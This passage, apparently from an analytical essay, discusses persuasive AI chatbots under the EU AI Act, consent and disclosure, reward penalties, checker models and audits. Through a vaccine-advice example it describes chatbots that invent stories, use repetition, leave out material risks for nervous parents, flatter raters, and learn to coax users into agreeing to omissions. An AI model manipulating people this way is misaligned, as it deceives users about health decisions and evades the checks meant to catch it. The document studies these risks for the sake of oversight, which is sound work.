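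The rules are clearest about the invented paediatrician. The Commission is lenient about chatbots that make things up by accident if the company has warned users and added safeguards, except on sensitive subjects such as health. Even so, the Act doesn't ban the story unless it does significant harm. European consumer law might, because it doesn't require significant harm. It would apply more easily to a company selling vaccines than to a health ministry giving them away.

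### Disclosure and consent

The AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They require companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. A user who knows this still doesn't know how the chatbot will try to persuade her. The chatbot could also disclose that it is trying to change her mind, which methods it uses and what kinds of facts it leaves out.

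Disclosing its aim should make an honest chatbot only slightly less persuasive, since evidence still changed conspiracy believers' minds when they knew what the AI was trying to do. Disclosing the method affects the three cases differently. If the chatbot admits that the paediatrician is imaginary, the story becomes an illustration rather than evidence. If it admits that it is repeating a claim to make it feel more familiar, the repetition may work anyway. The AI Act addresses this problem by also banning techniques that people know about but can't resist.

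Consent can justify more than disclosure can. According to the Commission, an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language isn't manipulative if it works transparently and people freely agree to use it. The Commission doesn't mention consent in its example of the stop-smoking chatbot, which falls outside the ban only because it does no significant harm. A rule against manipulating people even toward true beliefs would allow the language app on those terms, but the chatbot only if people had agreed to it.

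Consent works best when it covers what the chatbot leaves out. If the mother says, "Only tell me about serious risks," she has reason to expect omissions, and the chatbot can leave out the fainting without misleading her. She could also ask it to drill her on facts she has already checked, as people do before an exam. It makes less sense for her to agree in advance to be lied to. Under the Model Spec, she could tell the chatbot to persuade her by any means, true or false, but she would then have good reason to doubt every story it told her.

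A designer shouldn't let the chatbot obtain the consent itself. If it earns more reward once a parent has agreed to omissions, it will learn to get parents to agree. A fixed form that appears before the conversation would prevent this, as long as the default is full information and parents who refuse still get help.

### Checking for subtle means

A hard constraint is only as good as the check behind it. Take the parent who starts at 0.1, and suppose that a checking model catches 10% of inventions and wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts. Honesty then beats invention only if the penalty is above 12. At 12, an honest account has an expected reward of

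0.20 − 0.05 × 12 = −0.40

so the chatbot does best by saying nothing. If the checker catches 90% of inventions and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts, a penalty of 0.7 is enough, and it costs the honest account less than 0.01. A designer with a poor checker can't make up for it with a harsher penalty.

El-Sayed and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a Google unit, has already trained models to recognise fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. A developer could use such a model to block replies before anyone sees them, or to adjust the reward during training. Human raters are less reliable at spotting subtle means of persuasion. They may not notice that a chatbot is flattering them, and may rate it more highly for it, which would train it to flatter more.

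Researchers also test whether models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and OpenAI has since built its own tests, described in Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). But an average is a poor measure of a hard constraint, because a chatbot that obeys a rule in 99% of conversations still breaks it in 10,000 out of every million.

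Experiments could detect means of persuasion that a reader of the transcript would miss, though they need real people. To test for repetition, researchers could show half the participants the same conversation with the repeated sentences removed. Both groups would see the same evidence, so if those participants believe the claim less than the others do, the repetition had an effect. To test for omission, someone could tell the mother about the fainting after the chat and ask again how safe she thinks the vaccine is. If her credence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the omission had kept it higher, and the fact was material to her.

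Other omissions show up only across many conversations. Suppose the chatbot mentions fainting to 40% of calm parents and 5% of nervous ones. Leaving it out of a single conversation with a nervous parent looks like reasonable editing, but a few hundred conversations would reveal that the chatbot is hiding the risk from the parents most likely to react to it. An outside auditor could find that pattern only if the company shared its conversation records, which contain parents' questions about their children's health.
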